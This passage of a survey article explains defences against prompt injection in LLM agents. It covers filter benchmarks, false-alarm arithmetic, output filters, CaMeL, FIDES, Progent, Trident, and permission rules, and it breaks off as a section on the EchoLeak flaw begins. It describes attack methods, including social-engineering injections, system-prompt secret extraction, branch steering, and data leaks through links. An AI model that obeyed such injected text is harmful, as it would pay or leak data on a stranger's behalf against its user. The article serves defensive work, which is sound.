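| Filter | Attacks caught: BIPIA | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped |
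|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 59.8 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 2.1 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 17.5 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 28.9 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

A developer who chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would get a filter that misses nearly everything in AgentDojo. At its default setting, it also flagged a tool result that only confirmed a password change. Liu traces the difference to training. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts, which contained none of the attacks he tested but surrounded other attacks with the same kinds of documents. The training data also included most of the attacks he planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those no more often than the attacks it wasn't trained on (52% against 56%). Horizon-Labs's training data included none of the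 attacks, but it did include injections planted in documents and tool results.

Liu tested only fixed attacks, so he treats the detection rates as upper bounds on what the filters would achieve against an adaptive attacker. False alarms don't depend on the attacker, so a firm can check its own rate by running a filter over a month of ordinary mail. Filters that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark usually did so on the other.

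### When almost every document is harmless

Even a filter with excellent test scores can produce mostly false alarms. In a hypothetical example, an application reads a million documents, of which 100 are hostile. Its filter catches 95% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Documents | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

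The filter raises 10,094 alarms, of which 95 are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if a share r of documents is hostile, and the filter catches a share h of those and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the share of alarms that are real is

hr / (hr + f(1 − r))

Catching more attacks hardly helps. A filter that caught all 100 attacks instead of 95 would add only five real alarms to the 10,094. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless documents. Checking all the alarms at a minute each would take about 168 hours, or a month of full-time work, to find 95 attacks.

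Published filters show the same pattern. Shire and Kim (2026) calculated in *PIDS-Bench* that 89% of their best filter's alarms are real when one input in ten is an attack, but only 7% are real when one in a thousand is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that search the record of an agent's actions for signs of an attack. With 2% of runs under attack, one of these detectors raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. The invented rate of 100 in a million is lower than any of these rates, but still far higher than the eight pages in a million that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed on the public web.

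False alarms are also more common on some topics than others. Shire and Kim's best filter wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless inputs but 31% of harmless prompts on topics close to security, which they had selected from public collections. Adding 419 harmless security-related examples to the filter's training data cut false alarms on test prompts of the same style from 48% to 0.1%, but barely changed the rate on the public prompts. They chose the public prompts to be difficult, so 31% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. It does suggest that a firm whose staff write about computer security all day would get many false alarms from this filter.

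The small error rates also add up within a task. If an assistant reads 50 messages to answer one question, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 39%.

### Hostile text that gives no orders

Filters most easily detect text that looks like an attack, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions, but attackers can avoid such wording. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. In 2025, outside researchers reported one such message, which read like routine office correspondence and worked on ChatGPT in half of their tests. According to OpenAI, filters between an agent and the outside world do not usually catch fully developed attacks of this kind.

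A filter that looks for commands may correctly classify such a message as a business email, because its wording isn't what makes it hostile. To detect the attack, the filter would have to determine whether the message is true and whether the sender has the authority to make the request. OpenAI compares this to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. Similarly, only someone who knows the print shop's account can spot a forged invoice. Hines and colleagues note that the same sentence requesting a money transfer may be harmless from a user but an attack in a document. A classifier that receives only the sentence has to give both the same score.

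Giving the detector the user's request as context helps somewhat. Liu gave two general-purpose models the request along with each tool result and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. At a 1% false alarm rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers did. One of the two models caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks that altered how the assistant carried out the user's own task. Liu notes that his question concerned actions, so a different question might have caught more of these attacks and raised more false alarms.

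### Checking what leaves the system

An output filter checks the model's reply before it reaches anyone. The simplest kind uses ordinary code to search the reply for any of a list of strings that must never get out, such as a password, and blocks the reply if it finds one.

In April 2026, Deep, Emmons and colleagues compared this with other common defences in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's system prompt and had an attacking model try to extract them by direct injection. The attacking model sent ten messages per round, saw the replies and revised its approach, for up to 500 rounds. Both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. Software scored each reply from 0 to 1 by searching it for the secrets and for pieces of the system prompt. A reply containing all three secrets scored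 at least 0.9. The table shows how long each of the nine configurations lasted before a reply reached that score.

| Defence | Rounds until a critical leak |
|---|---|
| None | 9 at most |
| Input filter using fixed patterns and a model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
| Priority levels stated in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
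| All defences except the output filter | None in 500 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |
| All defences together | None in 500 |

Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, which is true of each defence used alone. But when all of them were used together without the output filter, they let through 23 leaks in 5,000 attacks, and the worst scored 0.1, lower than a reply containing even one secret would score. The exact order in the table deserves little weight, because a single long run could easily end ten rounds earlier or later by chance. Several defences that later failed had leaked almost nothing after 25 rounds, so a short test would have badly misled a developer.

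The two configurations with an output filter had no recorded leaks in further tests. Deep and colleagues report 15,000 attacks across six runs, but they also give 5,000 attacks per run, which would make 30,000. The larger problem is that the filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches, so if the model had reworded or encoded a secret, the filter would have let it through and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends its product. The result is good evidence that an exact-match filter stops a model from revealing a secret verbatim, but it doesn't establish that no information got out.

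The filter's job was also unusually easy because the developer knew all three secrets in advance, so the code only had to compare text with a short list. No such list exists for actions, since the tool call for a payment looks the same whether the account belongs to a thief or to a new supplier. For secrets, Deep and colleagues also recommend an even simpler remedy, which is to keep them out of the prompt and let separate software use the password when a tool needs it.

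Some output filters attempt the harder job of judging whether an action fits the user's request. Shi and colleagues gave a separate model the request and the proposed tool call, but none of the untrusted text, and asked whether the call was plausible. If the user wanted a summary and the agent is about to send an email, the checker can detect the mismatch without reading the hostile message. This was the strongest defence in their comparison, but it struggles when the attacker wants something close to what the user wants. The bookkeeper asked for a payment, so the checker would probably approve one to the stranger.

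OpenAI uses a narrower check in ChatGPT, called Safe Url. It detects when the assistant is about to send information it learned in the conversation to a third party, for instance inside a web address. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way. Because the check depends on where data is going, it can work even if the message that misled the agent was entirely convincing.

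### What defences cost ordinary users

In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) measured leaks, as Deep and colleagues did, and also how defences affect people with no bad intentions. They work at Lakera, which sells a prompt filter and runs Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. They randomly assigned players to different models, applications and orders of defences, and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,402 players in late 2024.

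They score a defence by

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR

where Q is security, R is usability, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to usability. Their usual measure of Q is the share of attackers who never succeed, and of R the share of ordinary sessions that the defence never blocks.

Counting blocked requests missed some of the loss of usability. With strong security rules in the system prompt, the chatbot gave noticeably shorter and different answers to ordinary questions, even when it refused nothing. Measured usability also depended heavily on which requests the researchers counted. Defences that seemed harmless on 1,000 general prompts could look much worse on 60 legitimate requests that Pfister and colleagues had written to resemble attacks.

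The study compared three defences: a check for forbidden strings, a second model that looked for malicious behaviour, and a long set of rules in the system prompt. Players got past the string check by having the chatbot disguise the password, which is the weakness that Deep and colleagues could not measure. When the researchers tested a sample of attacks against all three defences, only 14.5% failed against every one. The defences seem to catch different attacks, so combining them improves security. But blocking a message whenever any one defence flags it also combines their false alarms, and for some values of λ, the best rule blocked a message only when more than one defence flagged it.

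When sessions ended after three alarms, the combined defence stopped 75% of the attacks that had slipped past all three defences individually, because many of the people behind them had already set off alarms with earlier attempts. A limit of three can also end far fewer harmless sessions than a limit of one. If each of 50 harmless requests has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the session has a 39% chance of at least one alarm but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. An attacker whose messages each have a 95% chance of setting off an alarm has about a 14% chance of getting anything past the filter before the third alarm, compared with 92% if allowed 50 attempts regardless of alarms.

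These results come from a password game with direct attacks on models that are now old. The researchers also assembled the ordinary sessions artificially from single prompts. The method would work less well for an email assistant, which can only block the sender's address, because an attacker can switch to a new one.

### The case for filters

A small classifier can filter text without changes to the main model and adds only milliseconds. It can run while the main model is working, because the application can discard the answer if the classifier raises an alarm. This small overhead is worth accepting to stop attackers who copy an old attack from the internet and send it unchanged. The best filter in Liu's comparison caught more than 80% of the fixed attacks on both agent benchmarks, with almost no false alarms.

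They also create a log of scores. If a firm's assistant pays the wrong account, the firm can look in the log for the highest-scoring messages the assistant read before the payment, even if none scored high enough to set off an alarm.

A filter's usefulness depends on what the developer makes the application do with a flagged document. If it deletes every flagged document, the firm in the invented example loses 9,999 harmless ones to stop 95 hostile ones. If the assistant may still summarise a flagged document but may not make a payment after reading it, most false alarms barely inconvenience the bookkeeper.

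## Designing the system so that injected text cannot choose the action

Training and filtering both aim to keep the model from obeying injected instructions. A system-level defence assumes that the model will sometimes obey them, and uses ordinary code between the model and its tools to restrict which actions can run. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, tested this on two small open models with 156 planted instructions each. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of cases. With code that allowed only what the user's task required, the action went through in 1.3% and 7.7% of cases. The test used a fixed set of attacks, but the code would have blocked the same actions however the attacker had persuaded the model.

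### One model that plans and one that reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the assistant into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, which he called the controller, passes material between them.

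Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a summary of her latest email. At the privileged model's request, the controller fetches the email, stores the text under a name such as $VAR1, and returns only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, so the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to display $VAR2, without having read any of the stranger's text. Willison allowed the privileged model to see the quarantined model's answer only if the controller can check that it belongs to a fixed set of categories.

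This design gives the assistant the separate parts that a single model lacks, but Willison himself called it "pretty bad". It makes the assistant harder to build and worse to use, and one programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

Two years later, Google DeepMind researchers found a gap in the split, which protects the choice of action but not its details. To pay the invoice, the privileged model has to get the account number from the quarantined model. The stranger's message can make the quarantined model return the stranger's account number, and the controller will then put it into a payment that the bookkeeper really did request.

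### The print shop's invoice in CaMeL

The same researchers, Debenedetti and colleagues, built a system called CaMeL to close the gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes an example much like the bookkeeper's. CaMeL would handle her invoice roughly as follows.

1. The privileged model reads only her request and the tool descriptions. From these it writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python:

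```
messages = search_mailbox("print shop invoice")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", messages)
send_payment(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. At the second line, the interpreter gives the messages to the quarantined model and requires an answer in a set form, here an account number and an amount.
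4. The interpreter labels every value. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe two kinds of label, one for the sources of a value and one for who may read it. Anything derived from an email keeps the email among its sources.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels. The function returns "allow" or "deny", with a reason.

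If a hostile message contains an instruction to forward the firm's correspondence, the quarantined model may follow the instruction. But it has no tools, and no line of the plan forwards anything, so it can at most return a wrong value.

A different message might supply a false payee. The plan stays the same, but the quarantined model returns that payee's account number, labelled as coming from an email. If the policy accepts only accounts in the firm's ledger, the interpreter refuses the payment or asks the bookkeeper about it, even if no part of the system recognises the message as an attack.

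The same check lets the print shop's genuine invoice through. A better plan would take the account from the ledger and use the email only for the amount.

The label for readers protects against leaks. If the plan sends the invoice to the firm's accountant and a hostile message supplies a false address, the policy can block delivery because the holder of that address isn't allowed to read the invoice. The design also improves privacy because the company that supplies the planning model never needs to see the firm's mail, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the firm's own computer.

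Aljumaily and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports the same figures, but as results under attack. It also reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so each task costs nearly three times as much to run.

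The loss can be much larger with other models. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a competing system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo. Without attacks, CaMeL completed 42% of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 46% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 83% and 87% for undefended agents.

### Labels that follow the text

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older technique in which software labels data, carries the labels through every step and checks them before any consequential action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues used this technique to build a system called FIDES at Microsoft (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

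FIDES labels each piece of data for integrity, meaning whether an outsider could have influenced it, and for confidentiality, meaning who may read it. When it combines two pieces, the result keeps the restrictions of both. If either piece is untrusted, so is the result. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one message, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

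Two policies use these labels. One permits a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. The other permits a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. A developer can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example by letting the body of a message contain untrusted text while still requiring a trusted recipient.

Applied naively, this would leave an assistant unable to act after it reads one outside email, because everything it does next depends on untrusted text. FIDES therefore hides such text in named variables, as Willison proposed, but only where the text would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planning model still sees trusted fields, which may include dates and amounts.

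CaMeL writes its whole program at the start, but FIDES chooses one step at a time and can use the results of earlier steps. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request in her mail, FIDES can have the quarantined model check whether an email contains a request and restrict the answer to yes or no. The answer is still untrusted, but a policy may accept it because a yes or no, unlike free text, cannot carry an instruction.

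Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in each of its four settings, without attacks.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with policies | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the settings. That was 8 percentage points more than an ordinary agent under the same policies, but well below the 84% completed by an agent with no policies. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 points. Many of the failures in banking were by design, because the task was to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

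With the policies on, no attack succeeded. With them off, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. Hiding the text therefore helped a good deal, but the guarantee came from the policies. The labels had an unusual advantage because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm has no such list and must work out which fields an outsider can write to. Costa and colleagues also left out the forced yes-or-no answers, which most AgentDojo tasks did not need, so we can learn little about that feature from the results.

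### Rules for each tool call

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent read everything and checks only its tool calls. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, for example that the agent may send a Slack message only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason, so the agent can try something else. Unlike with CaMeL and FIDES, a developer can add Progent to an existing agent without rebuilding it.

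A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Since hostile text could influence those proposals, a program called a solver compares each new set of rules with the old one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, Progent automatically accepts new rules P′ only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Any other change needs approval. The agent's permissions can therefore shrink on their own but never grow.

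On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the researchers imitated a careless user by approving every request for wider permissions. The first set of rules alone brought the rate down to 2.5%. About 6% of updates needed approval.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on complete and correct rules, and that hostile text may cause an update to loosen them. The approval step addresses the risk of loosening only if someone checks the requests. The objection about incomplete or incorrect rules is harder to answer. If the initial rules let the bookkeeper's assistant pay any account, they already allow payments to the stranger's account, so the attack can work without loosening them.

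### Six patterns and their trade-offs

Some applications don't need a system this elaborate. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, set out six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
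|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | The developer has to foresee every useful request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Hostile text can still change the details of a call |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can still get itself misclassified |
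| Dual LLM | Willison's split between a privileged and a quarantined model | The quarantined model can return false values |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before reading anything untrusted, as in CaMeL | Hostile text can still change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's words before the model writes its answer | It mainly addresses direct injection |

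Map-reduce suits the search for the print shop's invoice. A separate copy of the model reads each message and answers only whether it contains an invoice. Injected text in the stranger's message can make the model count that message as an invoice, but a fraudster could do that anyway by sending an actual invoice. The injected text cannot affect how the assistant treats the other messages.

Each pattern gives up some generality for security. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they advise developers to build agents for narrower jobs. They expect an email and calendar assistant to lose little by planning ahead, because outside text should rarely determine which actions it takes. That seems optimistic, given how often Ma and colleagues saw users let such text determine the details of an action, or the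 action itself. In one of the case study's own examples, the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The assistant can plan the search and the reply in advance, but the sender still decides what it searches for.

### What the guarantee depends on

For a system like CaMeL, the guarantee is that text in an email cannot add a tool call to the plan, change the order of the calls or put a value into a call whose policy forbids it. This holds however the attacker words the message. The chance of success per attempt is zero for a forbidden action, so the attacker gains nothing by trying again. But the guarantee rests on several assumptions:

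- The request is really the user's. Willison warns that a user who pastes in text from a stranger gives it the user's own authority.
- The policies are right. CaMeL's developers concede that users have to write and maintain them, and small mistakes matter. Aljumaily and colleagues took 33 variants of attack that would do harm if executed. A list of permitted tools let through 27, simple checks on the arguments let through 18, and more careful checks let through 6. Only one got past permissions tied to the particular task.
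- The labels are right. A sender's address is trustworthy only if the mail server has verified it. In the released version of FIDES, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, data whose label a developer forgot counts as trusted.
- The tools are honest. *Trident* assumes that they do what their specifications describe and correctly report details such as the sender of an email. A doctored tool from an outside supplier would break this assumption.

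A policy that checks one call at a time can also miss a harmful sequence, such as several payments that are each under a limit but together exceed it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole plan before CaMeL runs any of it. Their software translates the plan, which is a program, into a simplified model of every path it could take. It then tests these paths against rules for the entire run, such as never taking a certain action without prior approval. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path as a counterexample and tries again. Because the translation simplifies the program, the check may reject some safe plans.

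### Attacks that break no rule

Injected text can make a summary misleading without causing any forbidden action. If the bookkeeper asks what arrived today, the quarantined model may write whatever the stranger wants, and the controller will display it. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make FIDES produce an empty summary. A developer can forbid untrusted text in a tool call, but an assistant can't summarise email without showing untrusted text to its user.

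False content can also pass through a permitted action. A forged bill from someone posing as the print shop could lead the assistant to overpay the real print shop, up to the policy's limit. Aljumaily and colleagues give the examples of a permitted report that contains falsehoods and a permitted email that links to a fraudulent site. When they simulated a model that always obeyed the attacker, their strictest monitor still let something through in 23% of cases, with an average harm of 0.69 out of 10. But the harm score depends on the tool used, not the content, so a false report counts as minor whatever it leads someone to do.

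Attackers can also influence a choice among legitimate options. Progent's scope excludes attacks that make an agent favor one seller's product over another's, because buying either is within the agent's permissions. Permitted actions can leak information too. An assistant that accepts a meeting invitation reveals that its user is free at that hour, even if it sends no confidential text.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

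A more basic objection is that many useful tasks cannot be planned until the agent has read something. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) gives the example of a request to investigate an outage and fix whatever is broken, where the repair depends on the diagnosis. The same is true of open-ended research and of writing that responds to feedback. *Kaer* (2026) points out that a plan written beforehand can overcome an unexpected obstacle only if it already contains the necessary steps.

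Agents that operate a computer seem an especially hard case. They look at the screen, click or type, then look again. The same click may log in or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless has the privileged model write the entire plan before the agent looks at the screen. The plan contains branches for many possible situations, such as a page that opens with a cookie notice. A quarantined model describes the screen, another call checks the description against a condition in the plan, and ordinary software follows the matching branch.

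These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues tested them on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. They report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model, and improves on a small open model by up to 19%, though both figures need to be interpreted with some care.

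The 57% comes from 109 tasks, apparently the ones that Claude had solved without the defence. The protected agent solved 62 of them when it had five attempts at each, and 31, or 28%, on the first attempt. Multiple attempts help in practice only if there is a way to identify which one worked. The 19% is the relative increase from the 24.4% of tasks that the unprotected model solved to the 29.0% solved within three attempts with the defence. Both percentages count 30 tasks that the benchmark treats as solved by default. Excluding those tasks, the protected agent solved 15% on its first attempt.

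The evidence for browsing is thinner. The protected agent solved 8 of the 14 Chrome tasks in Claude's set within five attempts. With the small open model, it solved 10 of all 46 Chrome tasks within three attempts. Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES, which performed about as well but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for the version based on CaMeL, because it called the planning model again at every step.

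An agent that plans in advance can still take the wrong branch of its plan, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A deceptive element on a web page misleads the quarantined model about what is on the screen, and the agent follows a path that the plan contains but the user would not have chosen, for instance to an attacker's website. They left out CaMeL's policies, because a rule about a click at certain coordinates means little unless the system knows what is there. They had other models check the screen and the page's code, but both of their attacks got past these checks.

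### Letting a stranger's text influence the plan a little

*Trident* does not plan everything in advance. In its main example, which is similar to the bookkeeper's, a manager forwards a caterer's email with an invoice and some further requests, and asks the assistant to take care of them. The email has to influence what happens, so the system limits how much influence it has.

Trident's planning model never reads the email. It queries a quarantined model and receives only answers from a fixed range, such as whether there is an invoice and which of three known suppliers sent it. The planning model can refer to free text by a variable name but cannot read it, as in FIDES. A third model writes the policy before the email is read, partly by choosing from templates written by an administrator. One template permits a single payment of up to $5,000 to a supplier's account if the account comes from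 the firm's records. The email can determine which known supplier the assistant pays, but it cannot introduce a new account.

The system also measures the influence in bits. A yes-or-no answer counts as 1 bit, and a choice among k options counts as log₂ k. If the total is limited to n bits, and everything else stays the same, the attacker can choose among at most 2ⁿ courses of action. The two questions about the invoice add up to about 2.6 bits, which allows six courses of action. The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof by computer, but the bound is loose in practice. A typical run on their harder tasks used at least 24 bits, enough for nearly 17 million courses of action. They attribute their security results to the policies, the user's review and hiding the text, since the limits never took effect.

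Their new benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in all but two, part of the plan depends on the content. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed under attack with two models. The last column gives the percentage of attacked runs in which the attacker succeeded when someone approved every request, as a range across the models tested.

| System | Tasks completed: GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed: Sonnet 4.5 | Attack success |
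|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20 | 59 | 13–68 |
| CaMeL | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| FIDES without approvals | 5 | 3 | 0–0.1 |
| FIDES with approvals | 37 | 75 | 6–7 |
| Progent | 35 | 56 | 7–42 |
| Trident | 54 | 64 | 3–5 |

The objection to planning in advance holds for CaMeL on these tasks. With GPT-4.1, its policy blocked a call that contained nothing from the attacker in 574 of 1,215 runs, because the call depended on untrusted data. Trident does much better, but its developers also designed the benchmark and wrote its policies by hand. Replacing those with generic policies made little difference in one further test. FIDES with approvals beat Trident on Sonnet 4.5, though it prompted the user more often. Each Trident run cost $0.10 to $0.24, compared with at most about $0.05 for an undefended agent.

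Much of the difficulty remains when the choice and number of actions depend on the content. Trident completed only 22% to 41% of attacked runs on the 18 such tasks. On three tasks, the user asked the assistant to do whatever an email said, and attacks succeeded in 14% to 28% of runs when someone approved every request. Trident's developers accept that no policy can always separate the user's intention from the attacker's when the user gives such an instruction. If the bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay the print shop, code can check the payment against what she asked for, but if she asks it to do what the latest email says, the only description of the task may be one the stranger wrote.

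## Limits built into products and platforms

Designs such as CaMeL use the user's request to determine which tool calls to allow. A product can also have limits that stay the same for every request. If the email assistant has no means of opening a web address, no message can make it open one, whatever the bookkeeper asked or the model outputs. These limits are cruder, but they work even when the request is as vague as "deal with my latest email". The supplier of a browser or a hosted assistant can also apply them to all its customers at once.

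### Common limits and what they cost

Most of these limits are older than language models. The most general is least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its job requires. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take there. An agent using the bookkeeper's login, for example, can open the whole mailbox even if its job needs only the messages about invoices. David C equates the possible impact of a prompt injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. A developer can therefore test each permission by asking what an attacker could do with it.

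| Limit | How it works | Harm it reduces | Function it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The assistant gets only the permissions its job needs | Misuse of unrelated accounts and tools | Requests outside the job fail or need a new permission |
| Isolated execution | Code written by the model runs in a sandbox, a closed environment separate from the rest of the computer | Damage to other files and programs | The code cannot use local files or software |
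| Restricted network access | The application contacts only approved sites, or none | Sending data to an attacker's server | Live information from all other sites |
| Blocked links and images | The application does not display links or load images in replies | Data leaving inside a web address | Clickable sources and pictures |
| Separate browser session | The agent browses without the user's logins | Actions in the user's accounts, and theft of data from them | Every site that requires a login |
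| Logging | The application records inputs, outputs and tool calls | Attacks that go unnoticed or happen again | Some privacy, and the time of whoever reads the log |

Links and images can leak data because their addresses can contain it, and following a link or loading an image sends the address to a server. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. The flaw leaked data only if the user clicked a link in the assistant's reply. Amazon dealt with a similar flaw in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links.

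Logging doesn't stop attacks by itself, but David C recommends it because a run of failed tool calls may reveal an attacker early. Logging has to happen where it can record the agent's requests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The research agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so a request that carried data out might have left no trace in the user's browser or on her employer's computers.

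### Rules for combining permissions

Permissions that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker whose text reaches an agent with all three may be able to make it send them the private data. Willison lists 17 cases since April 2023 in which researchers demonstrated this against real products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. He distrusts filters that catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security, and advises users to avoid combining the three.

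He also wrote that attackers could "easily" exploit it, which is less true of the best models today. But the advice doesn't depend on how often injections succeed. If an assistant has no way to send data out, an attacker can't use a successful injection to steal any.

The email assistant has all three permissions once it can read the bookkeeper's mail and send messages. But the trifecta is a rule about data theft, so following it may not stop the invoice attack, which steals money. Removing every means of sending data out would prevent a leak, but the stranger might still get paid, because a payment to the wrong account doesn't have to reveal anything private.

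Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers both. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, it says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

A payment changes something, so the invoice assistant has all three. Meta would not let such an agent act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

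Meta's options for an email assistant also apply to the invoice. An assistant that reads mail only from approved senders can pay the print shop, but it never sees a new supplier's first invoice. One that runs in a test environment, with no real mailbox or bank account, is safe but useless to the bookkeeper. The third option, which seems to suit an office best, is an assistant that reads everything but needs approval to send anything, or sends only to recipients the firm already trusts. This option also shows that the rule is looser than it first appears. Meta treats an assistant that can write only to trusted recipients as having given up the third property, so someone still has to decide how much restriction is enough.

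The word "sensitive" is also open to interpretation. Meta expects no meaningful harm from an agent that reads hostile text and can act but has no sensitive access. That holds only if the firm using the agent has correctly identified which systems are sensitive. For example, an agent that can post on the firm's public website could embarrass the firm without access to any private data.

The rule applies within a session, so an agent that needs all three properties can sometimes split its work. Meta's example is an agent that uses the internet, then permanently switches off outside communication before it opens internal systems. The bookkeeper's assistant could look up a supplier on the web this way before consulting the ledger. A new session counts as a fresh start only if it doesn't load notes that the assistant saved from a stranger's message. Meta also concedes that some popular uses will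 be hard to fit into the rule, such as background tasks with nobody available to approve anything.

David C quotes with approval a stricter rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The stranger can only send the firm an email, so once the assistant has read the stranger's message, it should lose its ability to search the mailbox or make payments.

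Taken literally, this rule also stops the assistant from paying the genuine invoice, because the print shop has no right to move money out of the firm's account either. A developer could instead split the job, much as CaMeL does, so that the session that reads the email can only prepare a draft payment. That session would then have no more power than a supplier who fills in a form.

### EchoLeak

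Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and files. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). A case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls it the first real-world prompt injection exploit in a production system that was "zero-click", meaning the victim didn't have to click on anything. The United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* adds that the victim didn't have to open or read the email carrying the attack.

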